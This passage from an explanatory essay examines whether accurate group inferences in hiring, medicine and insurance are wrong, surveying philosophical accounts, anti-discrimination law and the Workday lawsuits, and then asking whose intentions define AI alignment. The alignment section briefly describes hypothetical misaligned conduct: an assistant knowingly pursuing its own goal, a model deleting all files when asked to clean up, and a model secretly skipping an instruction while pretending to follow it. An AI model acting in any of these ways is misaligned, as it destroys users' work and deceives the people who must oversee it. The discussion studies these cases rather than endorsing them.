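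Eidelson's account survives this objection because its criterion is whether evidence reflects a person's choices, not whether it is statistical. But this criterion can be hard to apply. A test score reflects how much someone practised, what school she went to and how easily she reads, and the firm can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, gives a different reason to care about choice. She argues that citizens must be able to anticipate which facts the authorities will use to predict crime, and to keep those facts from being true of them. She therefore objects to treating unchosen characteristics as evidence of law-breaking. Similarly, an applicant can prepare for the firm's test but can't leave group B. But her argument is about criminal law and is hard to extend to hiring, since an orchestra can fairly prefer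 a musician with a naturally good ear, which nobody chooses to have.

### Carrying an earlier injustice forward

Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, has described two other ways in which an accurate inference can wrong someone. One is by demeaning them, or treating them as someone of lower standing. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, considers explicit classification by race or sex more likely to demean people than a neutral rule with unequal effects. The group's history also matters. Hosein (2018) argues that it is wrong for the state to profile African Americans or Muslims, even when this reduces crime, because it can give them good reason to believe they have an inferior political status. He argues that profiling white men may be permissible.

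If employers long kept members of group B out of skilled work, using a model that gives them lower scores repeats an old insult. Lower scores for people born in autumn would be strange but hardly insulting. One difficulty with calling the scores an insult is that the applicant sees only a rejection, and perhaps nobody at the firm looks at the part of the model that caused it. Someone who thinks a rule's meaning doesn't depend on who knows about it can reply that a person can be insulted behind her back.

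The other wrong Hellman identifies is compounding injustice. A decision-maker compounds an injustice if she takes it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting and thereby makes the harm worse. In one of Hellman's examples, a life insurer charges a woman more because her partner has abused her and abused women are more likely to die in the coming year. The price accurately reflects her risk, but it adds a financial loss to the harm of the abuse. In another example, an employer rejects Aliyah because she lacks skills that her unjustly underfunded school failed to teach.

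Suppose unequal schooling explains why group B's average skill is 10 points lower. The model then deducts 5 points from every member of group B, even an applicant who scored as well on the test as her rival from group A. Correcting the data wouldn't help, because they are already accurate. Hellman accepts that the firm may not know what caused the gap, and says it should act on its best evidence. The less likely it is that injustice caused the gap, the weaker the reason against using the inference.

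Hellman also accepts that other reasons can outweigh this one. The firm has a legitimate interest in skilled staff, and she thinks her principle may help only applicants who are slightly less qualified than their competitors. The gap between the two applicants here is that small, but she doesn't explain how to calculate how many points of expected skill an employer should give up.

Eidelson (2021) thinks Hellman's principle covers too much, as he explains in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*. Suppose a state uses a personality test to decide which prisoners are safe to release early, and one prisoner does badly because childhood abuse made him prone to violence. The state would want to use the same test in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson doesn't think the state is exploiting the abuse. Eidelson is more open to an objection if the state uses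 the history of abuse itself as a predictor.

The firm's test measures skill, which would be worth knowing whatever had happened in the schools. But if the schools had treated both groups alike, the groups would have the same average, and the label would add nothing to the prediction. Eidelson concedes that his argument may not affect Hellman's view of direct discrimination, because a decision-maker who uses the label makes use of an unjust pattern. Hellman's charge is therefore harder to answer for a model that uses the label than for one that uses only the score.

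The charge of compounding injustice also depends on who the applicant is. Eidelson imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice, and whom a decision-maker turns down because of a generalisation about Black candidates. There is little earlier injustice to compound, yet the decision seems just as troubling. He suggests that we are troubled by the decision-maker's apparent acceptance of the injustice behind the statistic. Hellman replied that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong, and that her intuitions and Eidelson's may simply differ. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks we can better explain Hellman's cases by a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off, perhaps along with a duty not to implicate oneself in injustice.

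### Costs that fall on the same people

Eidelson's own explanation concerns the combined effects of many decisions. He argues that inequality does more damage when it follows a visible line such as race than when the same amount is spread at random. Employers use the visible trait to judge people, who may respond in ways that confirm the judgement. Disadvantaged people often live near each other and share contacts, so one person's lost job also reduces the opportunities of friends and neighbours. Stigma leads others to accept the inequality as normal.

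Suppose the two applicants compete for one vacancy at each of ten firms. If every firm tosses a coin, the applicant from group B has a 99.9% chance of at least one offer. If every firm uses the model, she gets none. Yet each firm can truthfully say that it only reduced her chance of one job from 50% to zero.

Eidelson points out that even a perfect predictor would reproduce the pattern, since disadvantage leaves people with fewer of the qualities employers want. Imperfect prediction makes the pattern worse. In the earlier example, where a firm hires everyone whose estimated skill is above 60, suppose the two groups are the same size. Group B then makes up 24% of the applicants whose actual skill is above 60 but only 14% of those the model would select. Sandra Mayson, a legal scholar, similarly argues that racial inequality in criminal risk assessment comes from prediction itself, because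 it uses the past to guess the future.

This argument depends on the facts. If a bank relaxed its lending criteria to include more Black borrowers and many of them then lost their homes, the change could make the pattern worse, and Eidelson would favour the original criteria. The argument also doesn't give the rejected applicant a complaint of her own, because the reason to accept her is that her success would help improve society. Eidelson partly fills this gap by adding that it is worse to burden people who are already badly off through no fault of their own. But a poor applicant from group A could make the same complaint, so this can't explain why group membership matters.

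### Can the belief itself be wrong?

Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, argues that group differences create a problem for what people know, even before anyone acts on that knowledge. Someone who rejects racial categories but lives in a society structured by them either fails to take in accurate information about how groups differ, which makes some of her judgements worse, or takes it in and then has to spend effort controlling the associations it triggers. Gendler's "sad conclusion" is that living in such a society seems to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable.

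*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* replies that people don't activate everything they have stored in memory, and can arrange their surroundings so that the biasing associations stay inactive. The firm can do something similar more easily, because it can keep the group data for checking the model and leave them out of the predictions. It then loses only the accuracy that the group label added. A general-purpose language model is more like the person Gendler describes, since instructions to avoid bias made such models worse at answering factual questions about groups.

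Other philosophers deny that rationality and morality conflict here. Suppose 95% of the people from group B in an office building are cleaners, and a visitor concludes that a woman from group B is a cleaner when she is actually the managing director. On the usual view, whether his belief was justified depends only on his evidence, and 95% may be enough. Rima Basu and Renée Jorgensen (writing as Renée Bolinger) have defended *moral encroachment*, the view that a belief needs more evidence to be justified when a mistake would be morally worse. If that raises the standard to 99%, the visitor's belief was unjustified, and he could have avoided it without being irrational.

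A common reply is that the visitor wrongs the woman only by what he does, such as handing her a bin bag. If he had kept his guess to himself and asked her who she was, it would have harmed nobody. Basu and Mark Schroeder think a belief can wrong someone by itself, because people care how others see them as well as how others treat them. This is plausible between friends, but it is less clear that a guess wrongs a stranger if the person who made it never acts on it.

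The firm's model outputs an expected skill of 60, which is an estimate and not a full belief that the applicant is a weak worker. Jorgensen applied moral encroachment to full beliefs but not to degrees of confidence, so on that version the model's estimate is unobjectionable. The problem arises only when a manager reads the 60 and concludes that the applicant isn't good enough.

Designing a model to adjust its estimates for moral reasons would be a mistake, though some philosophers do extend moral encroachment to degrees of confidence. Suppose 40% of applicants with a certain record do well, but the firm reports 50% because the lower figure would be insulting. A manager who offers free training to everyone with less than a 50% chance of doing well will then leave these applicants out. The firm can avoid this by keeping the estimate accurate and changing the decisions based on it. Eidelson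 cites economists and computer scientists who recommend the same approach to decision-makers who care which groups they select.

A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute discusses whether COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, could wrong defendants through its predictive "beliefs", or at least do something analogous. The analogy seems weak, because people mind what others believe about them when it shows how those others regard them, and a risk score involves no such regard. The judge who reads the score forms a view of the defendant, so the argument applies more naturally to the judge.

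### Why a doctor may use sex or ancestry

Doctors also make group inferences, and often nobody objects. Suppose a man and a woman have identical test results, but men with those results have a 12% risk of a heart attack over the next ten years and women have a 6% risk. A drug halves the risk but causes a side effect as serious as a heart attack in 5% of people who take it. Treating 100 of these men would prevent six heart attacks and cause five side effects, while treating 100 of these women would prevent three and cause five. The doctor should therefore offer the drug to the man and not the woman. If she ignored sex and estimated both patients' risk at 9%, she would treat neither, and the man would miss a treatment worth having.

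The claim to be treated as an individual doesn't explain why the doctor's decision seems acceptable and the firm's doesn't. People choose neither their sex nor their membership of group B, and both the doctor and the firm give weight to the other evidence. The two cases differ in who benefits from an accurate estimate. The doctor uses it to choose what is best for each patient, including the woman who doesn't get the drug, while the firm uses it to choose what is best for itself. The applicant from group B would be better off if the firm knew less about her group.

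Hellman's principle explains another part of the contrast. If biology alone causes the difference in risk, there is no injustice to compound. Eidelson notes that this would also explain why the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed distinctions by sex that it attributed to biological differences. Differences by ancestry are less simple, because discrimination can damage health. But a doctor who gives a patient extra care because of a higher risk estimate reduces that harm, while an insurer who used the same estimate to raise the patient's premium would add to it. The accuracy of the estimate therefore can't settle whether using it is wrong.

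The contrast is weaker when patients compete for treatment. If a hospital gives its only intensive-care bed to whoever is more likely to survive, patients from a group whose health has suffered from injustice will tend to lose out, much as group B does in hiring.

Williams (2010), in *Risse and Zeckhauser on Racial Profiling*, doubts that a correlation is enough to justify profiling, even in medicine. He imagines a society in which platinum blondes have a higher rate of a serious sexually transmitted disease, although being blonde doesn't cause it, and argues that doctors shouldn't profile them. But whether profiling is wrong here seems to depend on what the doctors do. Compulsory testing of blondes would single them out and embarrass them. Mentioning a free test to a blonde patient in private seems harmless, and it could save her life whether or not her hair is causally linked to the disease.

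### Where the accounts disagree

None of these accounts implies that generalising is wrong in itself, or that accuracy is enough to justify it. Even Risse and Zeckhauser, who defend profiling, weigh its harms. On these accounts, the firm also has good reasons not to ignore the test and hire by group alone. Hiring by group alone would double the model's mean squared error, disregard what applicants had achieved and exclude everyone in group B. The table compares three of the accounts in harder cases.

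| The firm's situation | Respect for individuals | Compounding injustice | Patterned inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It uses the score and the label, and unjust schooling caused the gap | No objection | Objection | Objection |
| It uses only the score, and unjust schooling lowered group B's scores | No objection | Objection | Objection |
| It uses the score and the label, the gap has an innocent cause, and group B is worse off in society generally | No objection | No objection | Objection |
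| It uses the score and the label, the gap has an innocent cause, and group B is well off | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| It also ignores evidence of what applicants chose to do, and group B is well off | Objection | No objection | No objection |

Hellman might object in some of the cases with an innocent cause, since she leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. Even where her objection applies, the firm's reasons for wanting skilled staff may outweigh it.

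The firm can't tell from its records of scores, groups and ratings which objections apply. Those records could be the same whether unjust schooling or something innocent caused the gap, and whether or not group B does badly elsewhere. A model trained on them would make the same predictions in each case and be equally accurate.

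## What does the law say about accurate group inferences?

American and European anti-discrimination laws forbid some group inferences even when they are true, but only for listed characteristics, such as race, sex, age and disability, and only in certain activities, such as hiring and insurance. The customer-support firm could generally use the group label if A and B were people born in spring and people born in autumn, but if they were men and women, or two races, the model's accuracy would rarely excuse using it.

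### Accurate and still unlawful

The leading American case is *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made female employees contribute 14.84% more to their pensions than comparable men, because women lived a few years longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

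The Court accepted that women live longer on average. But it held that Title VII protects individuals, so "even a true generalization about the class" is not a good enough reason to disadvantage someone it doesn't fit. Many of the women would die sooner than the average man, after years of smaller pay cheques and with no benefit in return. The department couldn't know which women these were, but the Court noted that many employment decisions involve the same uncertainty, and that employers may not predict individual performance from the classifications Title VII forbids. The same rule would make it unlawful for the firm's model to deduct 5 points from an applicant because she is a woman, however well the deduction matched past records.

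The department also argued that women cost more. The Court replied that Title VII has no such defence, and that in any insurance pool the better risks subsidise the worse ones. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented. He agreed that an employer can't reject women for heavy labour because they are weaker on average, since an individual woman can prove that she is strong enough. But nobody can prove in advance how long she will live, so he would have let employers use sound group statistics for pensions. Burger's argument doesn't help the firm much, because the firm could give applicants another test.

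The European case is about insurance. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the 2004 directive required equal premiums and benefits for men and women in new contracts. But Article 5(2) let member states exempt insurers where "relevant and accurate" data showed that sex was a determining factor, in the words of a case summary by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and a consumer organisation and two individuals challenged it. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Article 5(2) with effect from 21 December 2012.

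The European court's reasoning was narrower than that in *Manhart*. The court relied on the directive's premise that men and women are in comparable situations when they buy insurance, and held that an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's aim. Still, the exemption had covered only accurate inferences, so the ruling stopped insurers from using inferences that were accurate.

### Where group data are allowed

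*Test-Achats* concerned sex, and European insurers still commonly price by age. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 lets many health insurers charge older adults up to three times as much as younger ones, but forbids them to price by sex. Both characteristics predict medical costs, so accuracy can't explain why the law treats them differently. One possible reason is that most people pay both the lower and the higher age-based prices over their lives.

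Title VII also has a narrow exception for jobs in which sex, religion or national origin is a "bona fide occupational qualification". This exception does not cover race. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on it to let Alabama exclude women from guard jobs involving close contact with inmates in its violent maximum-security prisons for men.

Federal law has a similar exception for age. Under *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), an employer who invokes it for safety reasons must show either that substantially all older workers would be unable to do the job safely, or that assessing them individually would be impossible or highly impractical. The second condition resembles Burger's argument about pensions. An employer would meet neither condition if the groups differed by only a few points in average customer-support skill and a usable test was available.

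### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American lawyers call the pension rule in *Manhart* *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, even without hostility. *Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that doesn't mention the characteristic excludes one group more than another without adequate justification. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress added it to Title VII in 1991, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

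A disparate-impact case has three steps. The applicant first shows that a particular practice causes a substantial gap. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose and that the employer refused to adopt.

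Suppose the firm ignores group membership and hires everyone who scores above 70. In the first textbook case, it hires 24% of group A and 7.9% of group B. Under a traditional rule of thumb, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign, and here group B's rate is about a third of group A's. The test can still be lawful, but the firm would have to show that scores predict how well people do the job, which is easier with sound performance records than with ratings from biased supervisors.

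A more accurate test isn't automatically a less discriminatory alternative. If the firm used the average of nine tests and made the same number of hires from two groups of equal size, it would hire 26% of group A and only 5.7% of group B, because the errors in a single test had partly hidden the difference between the groups. The firm might narrow the gap by using another model or a different measure of performance on which the groups are closer. Emily Black and colleagues argue that developers can often find several models with similar accuracy but different selection rates, and that companies should have a duty to search for them.

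EU law draws a similar line between *direct* and *indirect* discrimination. An employer can justify a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage if the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

### Models that use proxies

A court could still find disparate treatment after a firm deletes the group label, for example if an engineer chose postcodes because they stand in for race. A model can also find such proxies during training without anyone at the firm intending it, and with enough weak proxies it can make nearly the same predictions as a model that has the label. Whether that alone amounts to disparate treatment is unsettled in American law, so applicants usually rely on disparate impact.

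The firm may then have a good defence. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned in 2016 that disparate-impact law might excuse most accurate models, because a model's success at predicting job performance is evidence that it is related to the job. An inference that is clearly unlawful when the model reads group membership from a label could therefore be lawful when the model reconstructs group membership from other columns.

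European law treats some proxies more strictly. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. But most proxies don't match a group so exactly. Under the Commission's guidelines, insurers may price by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size affects risk in its own right.

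### Why a correction can be unlawful

Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An American employer who finds a disparity in such a test therefore may not lower the cutoff for the disadvantaged group, or set different cutoffs for each group to equalise false positive rates.

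New Haven discarded the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed. An employer can discard results for this reason only if it has strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact.

The same principle can rule out a correction that makes predictions more accurate. The most accurate model in the earlier example used group membership to correct for biased references. If the groups are races, that correction still treats people differently by race, and under the reasoning in *Manhart* its accuracy does not justify it.

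*Ricci* does allow employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A firm can therefore use group data to find that a reference is biased, then replace it for everyone. It is less clear whether the firm may train a model with a penalty for unequal selection rates. The finished model would apply one rule to everyone, but the firm would have chosen that rule partly for its effect on racial groups.

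### The position in late 2026

In the United States, disparate-impact liability remains in Title VII, but the federal government has largely stopped supporting it. In Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), President Trump told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority and to review pending cases that relied on it. He argued that this liability virtually forces employers to consider race. The order cannot repeal Title VII, and applicants can still sue.

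The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since gone further. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. The EEOC argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcement and might even promote discrimination, according to Greene (2026), *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. In October it rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records but said employers could keep lawful practices they had adopted because of it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring.

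Private lawsuits therefore matter more. The most important one about automated hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens applicants for other employers, in 2023. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join in an age discrimination claim. The Bloomberg Government report *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for that step as low.

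On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed two further kinds of claim against Workday to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the company can face claims under California law for screening it allegedly carried out from its headquarters there, even if the applicants live elsewhere. The judge also allowed a disability claim alleging that hiring tools can infer poor health by proxy, from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

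These rulings decide which claims may go ahead, and the court has not found that the software discriminates. Workday says its technology "looks only at job qualifications", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). That doesn't fully answer a claim about proxies, because a gap in someone's work history can be relevant to their qualifications and also be a sign of illness.

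In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, according to Law360's summary of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features assessed most of these people, that employers make the decisions, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the available data don't include it. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

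Evidence may also exist but stay private. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because the company's lawyers had curated the data, as Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

Some states and cities have added their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut has not allowed employers to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City requires annual bias audits that publish selection rates by sex and race, but sets no minimum rate. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation, though a state audit in December 2025 criticised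 its enforcement.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI for recruiting or evaluating candidates as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Employers who use the systems must monitor them and tell candidates about their use. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The duties for hiring systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

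### What the law adds to a specification

An engineer at an American firm could turn several of these rules into instructions. The model should not take race or sex as an input. The firm should apply the same cutoff to everyone, keep group data separately so that it can compare selection rates, and keep evidence that each input is related to the job. If those rates differ widely, the firm should look for an alternative that works about as well and narrows the gap.

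The engineer would still have to decide how close in accuracy an alternative must be, and how much information about group membership may remain in the other columns. American law also doesn't settle which fairness measure to use. A disparate-impact case starts from unequal selection rates, but the employer can justify them with evidence that the test predicts job performance.

The answers also depend on where the system operates. An insurer may use sex to price car insurance in many American states but not in the EU, even if the statistics are equally accurate in both places. A customer in one of those states who objects to being priced by sex has a weak legal case, even though EU law accepts the same objection.

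## With whose intention is such a model aligned or misaligned?

Whether the model is aligned can depend on whose wishes it is judged against, because doing what one person wants may mean acting against the wishes of another. For the customer-support firm, the possible standards include the training objective, the firm's wishes, what the firm would want after thinking it over, the applicants' interests, and public norms such as the law. The law on a model's inferences also varies from place to place.

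### What the different standards imply

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave an influential definition in a 2018 essay, *Clarifying "AI alignment"*. An AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it makes mistakes. In his example, an AI that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator likes them is aligned, even though the operator prefers oranges.

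The firm's ranking model isn't trying to do what anyone wants, since it only turns scores and group labels into predictions. The definition fits better if the firm asks an AI assistant to build the ranking. If the assistant uses the group label because it mistakenly thinks the director wants the best possible forecast, it is still aligned. If it knows she wants equal scores to count equally and uses the label anyway because it is pursuing something else, it is misaligned. The two rankings could be identical, so the firm couldn't tell from the predictions which had happened.

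Christiano's definition doesn't specify what counts as "what the operator wants". In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six things an AI could be aligned with: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. Whether the firm's model is aligned depends on which of these is meant.

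If the written training objective is the standard, the model is aligned, because it predicts ratings about as accurately as the data allow. But a model that perfectly predicted the ratings of biased supervisors would also meet this standard, so we can't use it to tell whether the objective was badly chosen.

If the firm's wishes are the standard, someone has to settle the dispute between its managers over whether equal scores should count equally. Past hiring decisions are a poor guide to those wishes, because if earlier managers turned down people from group B out of dislike, the decisions reflect a preference that the firm may now reject.

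The firm could instead ask what it would want if it understood the consequences. Suppose the two groups are the same size, with average skills of 60 and 50 as in the first textbook case, and the firm hires everyone whose estimated skill is above 60. The table compares this rule with hiring the same number of people by test score alone.

| | Score and group label | Score alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
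| Share of group A hired | 50% | 41% |
| Share of group B hired | 7.9% | 17% |
| Group B's share of all hires | 14% | 30% |
| Average skill of those hired | 65.3 | 64.9 |

Dropping the label more than doubles group B's share of hires and lowers the average skill of hires by about 0.4 points. A director who had asked for the most accurate forecast might decide that this loss is small enough to accept. Another director might see the same table and keep the label. A claim about what a director *would* want is also hard to check, since she may never have seen the table.

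The applicants' interests conflict because, with a fixed number of jobs, dropping the label helps group B at group A's expense. Gabriel discusses one way to handle such conflicts, John Rawls's idea of choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own place in society. An applicant who didn't know which group she belonged to would have a 29% chance of a job with or without the label. She would be indifferent if she cared only about that chance, but she would drop the label if she also wanted to avoid the risk of being in a group that hardly anyone hires from.

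Public norms give a clearer answer when they are laws, at least if the law protects groups A and B. Public opinion is less decisive. In Kuhn and Osaki's survey, Americans on average rated an employer's use of good group statistics close to neutral. Gabriel argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, not to discover the true moral theory. Besides the veil of ignorance, he considers human rights and formal methods of combining people's views. These might help a society decide whether employers may use group averages, but they don't settle how much accuracy the firm's engineers should give up.

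### Is unfair bias an alignment failure?

Some researchers want to keep questions like this separate from alignment. In a December 2022 essay, *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*, Christiano wrote that people will disagree about how AI systems should behave, but nobody wants AI to kill everyone. He worried that if companies used alignment techniques to make extremely cautious and inoffensive products, people who disliked the products would turn against alignment research. On this view, alignment is the problem of getting a system to do what its operators want, which is separate from the question of what they should want.

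The two problems have different remedies. If the director understands what the label does and wants the model to use it, better alignment techniques will only make the model use it more reliably. A new law, a lawsuit or an argument might change the outcome. Calling the model misaligned could also shift the blame from the director to the software.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, makes a similar distinction. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists "misaligned goals" and "harmful instructions" as different kinds of risk. A model has a misaligned goal if, for example, it deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". With harmful instructions, a model causes harm by doing what someone told it to do. If a firm knowingly orders a ranking by race, the risk would belong in the second category.

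Other writers count unfair bias as an alignment problem. Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem* devotes one of its first chapters to fairness and criminal risk scores. Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part, how to build values into a system, and a normative part, which values to build in. He argues that neither can be settled without the other, because the choice of technique affects which values a system can have.

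One reason to agree with them is that people often get a biased model without asking for one. In a standard example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way and nobody told it to avoid the vase. The firm's engineers may likewise never have told the model to treat equal scores equally. If the robot's behavior is an alignment problem, the model's treatment of group B seems to be one too.

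The comparison works only if the director would have given that instruction had someone asked her. In that case, both camps should accept that the model is misaligned with the firm. They disagree when the director would have said "use the label". In Christiano's sense, a model that obeys her is aligned, even if the result is unfair. Someone who includes moral values in alignment can call it misaligned, but must then say whose values count, since the director has values too. It seems clearest to always name the party, and to say here that the model is aligned with the firm but harms applicants from group B.

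Judging the model alone can also miss where the harm arises. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) distinguishes fairness harms at the model, system and societal levels. A model that is less accurate for one group because of biased training data has a model-level fault. The firm's model may have no such fault. The cutoff that turns a 5-point difference in estimates into a rejection is part of the hiring system around the model, and the unequal schooling that may lie behind the difference is part of society. The paper recommends that developers disclose how a system is put together and used, and evaluate it under different designs, so that others can decide what to do in context.

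### Five situations

People use the word "bias" for several situations that call for different responses.

| Situation | Example | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model did not learn the objective | A model learned to reward a referee's name on the form, and fails when every applicant has to give one | Misaligned with the objective and with anyone who wanted the model to meet it |
| The label misstates the target | A health system wants to find the sickest patients, but the model predicts their costs | Aligned with the written objective, misaligned with what the health system wanted |
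| The data are accurate but reflect earlier or self-fulfilling discrimination | Few people in group B train for a job, because employers reject their unclear test results | Aligned with a firm that wants only an accurate forecast, but against group B's interests |
| The prediction is right but its use is forbidden | An American employer deducts 5 points from an applicant because she is a woman | Misaligned with the law and with any firm that means to obey it |
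| The inference is accurate and its use is accepted | A doctor uses a patient's sex to estimate the risk of a heart attack | Aligned with the doctor, the patient and public norms |

More training data may help if the model did not learn the objective, as when a language model relies on uninformative proxies to rank people from examples in its prompt. In the other four situations, the model has learned what its designers trained it on, so any problem would remain in a more accurate model of the same label.

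*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the health example. It examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the programme.

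The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs over the following year. At any given score, Black and white patients went on to have about the same costs. But cost is a poor stand-in for need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less on average, partly because they had less access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cutoff for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

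Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models that differed only in the label. When the model predicted total costs, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. The share was 21% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, nearly twice the share for total costs.

The researchers also contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which found the same bias in national data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the label with one that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

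Adding race as an input to the original model wouldn't have solved the problem, because the model would have used it to predict costs better. The manufacturer's willingness to change the label suggests that it hadn't intended the result. But choosing cost made some sense, since programmes like this one are partly meant to save money. If a health system cared only about savings, understood the effect on Black patients and kept the old label, the algorithm would be aligned with that health system's wishes. Anyone objecting would then have to appeal to the patients' interests or to public norms.

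In the example where employers reject unclear results from group B, no better label is available because the model is already right about who is qualified. The firm may still have its own reason to regret the outcome, because employers would earn more if they all accepted unclear results and more people got training. A model can therefore serve each employer well even though employers as a group would prefer that nobody used it.

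Where a prediction is right, an engineer can't tell from the model and its data alone whether its use is forbidden or accepted.

### What OpenAI says it intends

No developer's published rules cover the firm's ranking model. If the firm instead gives the applications to a general-purpose language model, the model's developer also helps determine what it should do. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root-level rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, rank highest. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by those of the "developer", which here means a business that builds on the model, such as the firm, and then those of the user.

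The October 2025 version has a root-level rule called "Uphold fairness". When helping users make decisions, the model "shouldn't discriminate or show preference based on demographic details or protected traits", except where this is "legally or contextually required". In OpenAI's first example, a user asks the model to mark a proof of Pythagoras' theorem out of five for a student called Mike, and then the same proof for a student called Maria. The model should give both a 5, and giving Maria 4.5 would be a violation. In the second example, a user asks for average SAT scores by ethnicity and parental education. The model should give the figures, and refusing would be a violation. The sample answer adds that socioeconomic status and access to good schools influence the scores.

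Now suppose a manager asks the model to rank the two applicants who scored 70, and the groups are races. This case is harder than the example with the proofs, where the model can see the whole proof and the student's name adds no information. A test score of 70 leaves some uncertainty about skill, and group membership reduces it. The most natural reading of the rule is still that the model should rank the two applicants equally. Although the rule begins by telling the model to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details, and a statistician would call the group relevant, the wording about protected traits makes no exception for traits that predict something, and "required" is a stronger condition than "useful".

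Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should refuse even if the firm instructs it to deduct 5 points from everyone in group B, because the firm can't override a root-level rule. A model that refuses would then be aligned with OpenAI's stated intention and misaligned with the firm's. It should refuse openly, though, because pretending to apply the deduction while secretly leaving it out would break the Spec's default honesty rules, which forbid misleading the firm. The Spec also forbids the model to adopt goals of its own, such as enforcing law or morality.

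Other requests are less clear:

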